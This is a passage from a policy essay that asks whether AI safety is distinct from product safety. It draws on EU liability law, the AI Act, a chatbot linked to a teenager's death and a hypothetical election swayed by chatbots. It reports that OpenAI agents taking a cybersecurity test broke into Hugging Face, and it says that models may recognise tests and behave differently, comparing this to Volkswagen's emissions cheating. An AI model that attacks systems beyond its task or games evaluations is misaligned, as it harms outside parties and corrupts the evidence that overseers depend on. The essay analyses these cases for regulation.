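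The judge's distinction is difficult to apply to a chatbot, which mostly supplies words. A novel that upsets a reader isn't defective, but a chatbot that keeps a distressed child talking until three in the morning may have a design fault, even if each message would be harmless in a novel. European courts will face a similar question because, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the new directive covers software but not information such as media content.

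The company later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, which is like withdrawing a product from one group of customers. That could protect other children if the company can tell how old its users are.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI called the break-in an unprecedented security incident. Experts said it illustrated two risks policymakers had long identified: losing control over advanced AI systems and the use of models for cyberattacks.

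Hardly any of the usual ideas about product safety fit the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, not serving a customer. People are surely entitled to expect that an AI system won't break into another company, but the legal test for a defect applies to a product that someone has sold or put into service. Only natural persons can claim under the European Union's liability directive, so Hugging Face, as a business, would have to rely on other law. OpenAI could stop its agents, but this wouldn't undo the break-in.

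For the election, suppose 20 companies each run a chatbot that 250,000 voters use. None of the companies is trying to influence the result, but every chatbot slightly favours candidate B and causes 1% of its users to switch to her from candidate A. That is 2,500 switched votes per chatbot and 50,000 in total, which changes the margin by 100,000. B therefore wins by 40,000 votes instead of losing by 60,000.

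No single chatbot decided the election. If one company had removed its product, B would still have won by 35,000 votes. If only one chatbot had been available, she would have lost by 55,000. A lawyer would struggle to show that any one of them caused the outcome. The voters also had pleasant and mostly accurate conversations, and they were not injured by changing their minds. An inspector who examined the chatbots one at a time could therefore approve all 20.

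The AI Act's rules on models would help if most of the chatbots used the same model, because the AI Office could order its provider to correct it. The rules would help much less if the companies had built 20 different models from similar data.

### Does AI cause harm in new ways?

One possible difference, suggested by the Hugging Face case, is that AI can do harm before anyone sells it. The AI Act leaves a gap here because it generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. According to the recital on this exemption, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the aim is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

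The exemption has limits. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, even if customers never see it. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, the exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That term refers to planned trials with human participants and official approval, which hardly describes agents that unexpectedly attack another company. Just before the new powers took effect, Soares presented the break-in as an example of the systemic risk the Act is meant to address. If the agents' models were not yet on the market, though, it is less clear that the Act's duties would have applied to the test.

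Other safety laws already cover harm that occurs before release. A drug company needs permission before it gives an experimental medicine to volunteers, and a nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts a reactor, even though it will never sell the reactor. The risk of harm before release therefore distinguishes AI from consumer products such as pushchairs, but not from medicines or nuclear power. Lawmakers could address this risk in AI by requiring permission for dangerous tests.

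Harm to outsiders is a weaker candidate for what separates AI safety from product safety, because product safety already deals with it. Car makers have to consider pedestrians, and factory inspectors have to consider people who live downwind. The liability directive protects anyone a defective product injures, whether or not they bought it. The election example shows a more serious limit of product safety, since the damage is to a public institution and no individual has a claim. But people also harm public institutions without AI, which is partly why election law exists.

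A general-purpose model also has no fixed range of uses, which already troubles safety engineers. The maker of a pushchair can list most of its foreseeable uses, but a chatbot's foreseeable uses include nearly everything people do with language.

Regulators have ways to deal with products whose uses they can't fully predict. They test industrial chemicals for toxicity without knowing every product that will contain them. The European Union's amendment to the AI Act applies foreseeability to general tools. From 2 December 2026, companies may not market an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The rule covers even systems intended for other purposes. It works because lawmakers could name the harm in advance. A chemical's toxicity also stays much the same after testing, whereas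 a model may gain dangerous abilities when somebody connects it to new tools.

The argument from irreversible damage is that people may not be able to put things right when prevention fails. Recalls and compensation both depend on their being able to do so, at least partly. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and Soares reports that American lawmakers have proposed requiring such a kill switch. But if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it can't retrieve the copies.

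Liability also deters companies less when the possible damage exceeds what they could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a precaution that costs $5 billion and removes the risk would be worthwhile for society. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and fear of lawsuits alone would not justify spending $5 billion.

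The liability directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions where these apply, and regulators inspect reactors without waiting for an accident. Activities that risk irreversible damage should therefore require permission in advance instead of relying on compensation afterwards. This requires someone who can tell whether the precautions are adequate. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor will produce if its pumps fail, but AI developers have no comparably reliable way to calculate what a new model will do.

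Safety tests normally assume that a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in ordinary use, but AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Europe now also tests emissions on the road, where a car is less likely to recognise a test.

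In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, people had written the software that cheated the tests, and investigators could find it and ask who had ordered it. A model might learn to behave differently under testing without anyone intending it, and its developer could then report wrong results to regulators in good faith. Road tests are also practical because a car can do only limited damage, whereas nobody would let a model design a real virus to see whether it would. This difficulty with testing is the strongest of the proposed differences because it weakens the evidence that every other safeguard, including licensing, depends on.

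AI is arguably special because of its combination of features. Drugs can cause harm before release, and reactors can cause irreversible damage, but neither spreads over the internet or behaves differently during inspections. This combination is a good reason to give AI its own regulator, but it doesn't show that all AI safety research has a distinct subject, since much of it concerns systems with only one or two of these features. For example, the software in a driverless taxi has a fixed job, and its maker can correct it after an accident.

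### Missing knowledge

A clause in the liability directive suggests a better way to distinguish AI safety from product safety. It lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge up to the time the product left the manufacturer's control.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice only in very long conversations, and no existing test could have revealed this. The company might avoid paying the first person harmed on those grounds. If researchers then publish a test that finds the fault in an afternoon, the next company to sell such a chatbot can't use that defence. Neither can the first company if it still controls its product and leaves the fault in place.

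Product safety law mostly requires companies to apply existing knowledge, while AI safety researchers try to produce new knowledge, such as how to recognise a model that hides what it can do. Drug regulation and toxicology are related in roughly the same way. Officials enforce the rules by running established tests on each new medicine, and scientists invented those tests through research.

The need for research doesn't fully separate AI safety from product safety. Car makers do research on brakes, and some AI safety work, such as writing a hospital's safety case, applies established methods. But when a proposal aims to improve a product, a funder can usefully ask whether a competent company could already do the work if the law required it. If so, paying researchers to do it may achieve less than enforcing the law.

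### Reasons to welcome the overlap

Some people may think that seeking a distinct focus is a mistake, and that AI safety should become as much like product safety as possible, because product safety law imposes duties that officials can enforce. An AI provider can ignore a research paper on loss of control, but if it neglects the risk, the European Commission can investigate it, order it to make changes and fine it.

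Product law also has familiar remedies. The Florida mother's lawyers had to connect one app to one death. They didn't have to persuade the court that AI threatened humanity or predict what future chatbots would do.

Ordinary harms may also attract wider political support. Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that the American approach to AI safety included young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, and that these issues had some bipartisan support. Two of the three are familiar consumer protection concerns.

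Even so, product law is not enough on its own. Private lawsuits depend on an injured person who knows what happened and can afford to sue. When the parties settle, other companies don't learn what the law requires of them. The rules on systemic risk also require much of the forecasting that ordinary cases avoid, because a provider has to judge the chance of disasters that have never happened. These are reasons to supplement product law with research and advance inspection, not to exempt AI from it.

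### Which definitions keep a distinct focus?

The catastrophic-harm definition has the clearest focus. It excludes the taxi and the teenager's death, and it includes the election only if the damage to democracy is catastrophic. It excludes the Hugging Face break-in as an event, but includes research on similar agents if the research aims to prevent a much larger attack. Its drawback is that people who work on most of the harm AI has already done have to call their field something else. The definition also no longer separates AI safety from product law, only from ordinary product injuries, because the AI Act now deals with loss of control and biological weapons.

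The engineering definition hardly separates AI safety from product safety. In both product law and safety engineering, the question is whether a risk is acceptable in a particular use. The definition extends beyond consumer goods to hospitals, factories and power stations, but so does the rest of safety engineering. Its supporters may be content with this, because they think AI developers should have adopted engineers' methods long ago. They could narrow the focus by limiting the field to problems those methods can't yet handle, but then AI safety would no longer be simply a branch of safety engineering.

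The all-harms definition includes all four cases, provided the election result counts as harm to someone. It covers more than product safety, including harm with no marketed product, no defect and no injured user. But distinct focus requires something more specific than product safety, and this definition includes nearly all research on making AI products safer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could not exclude any of that research without giving up their main claim, that preventing harm from AI is enough to count as AI safety.

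A core definition can include the taxi near its edge, because driverless car companies already have strong reasons to stop their cars from dragging pedestrians, and better perception will probably help. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belong near the centre, since more capable agents might be better at breaking in. The election also belongs there if more capable chatbots are more persuasive. The teenager's death remains hard to place, since more capable chatbots could make such deaths rarer or more common.

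A drawback of this definition is that it separates AI safety from product safety only at the centre. An official deciding whether a proposal counts as AI safety at all gets the same answer as under the all-harms definition, so the overlap with product safety remains. The centre will also move as knowledge improves. Working out how to test whether a chatbot can help someone make nerve gas is difficult research today. Once researchers agree on a reliable test, running it on each new model could become a routine inspection, like checking whether a pushchair traps fingers.
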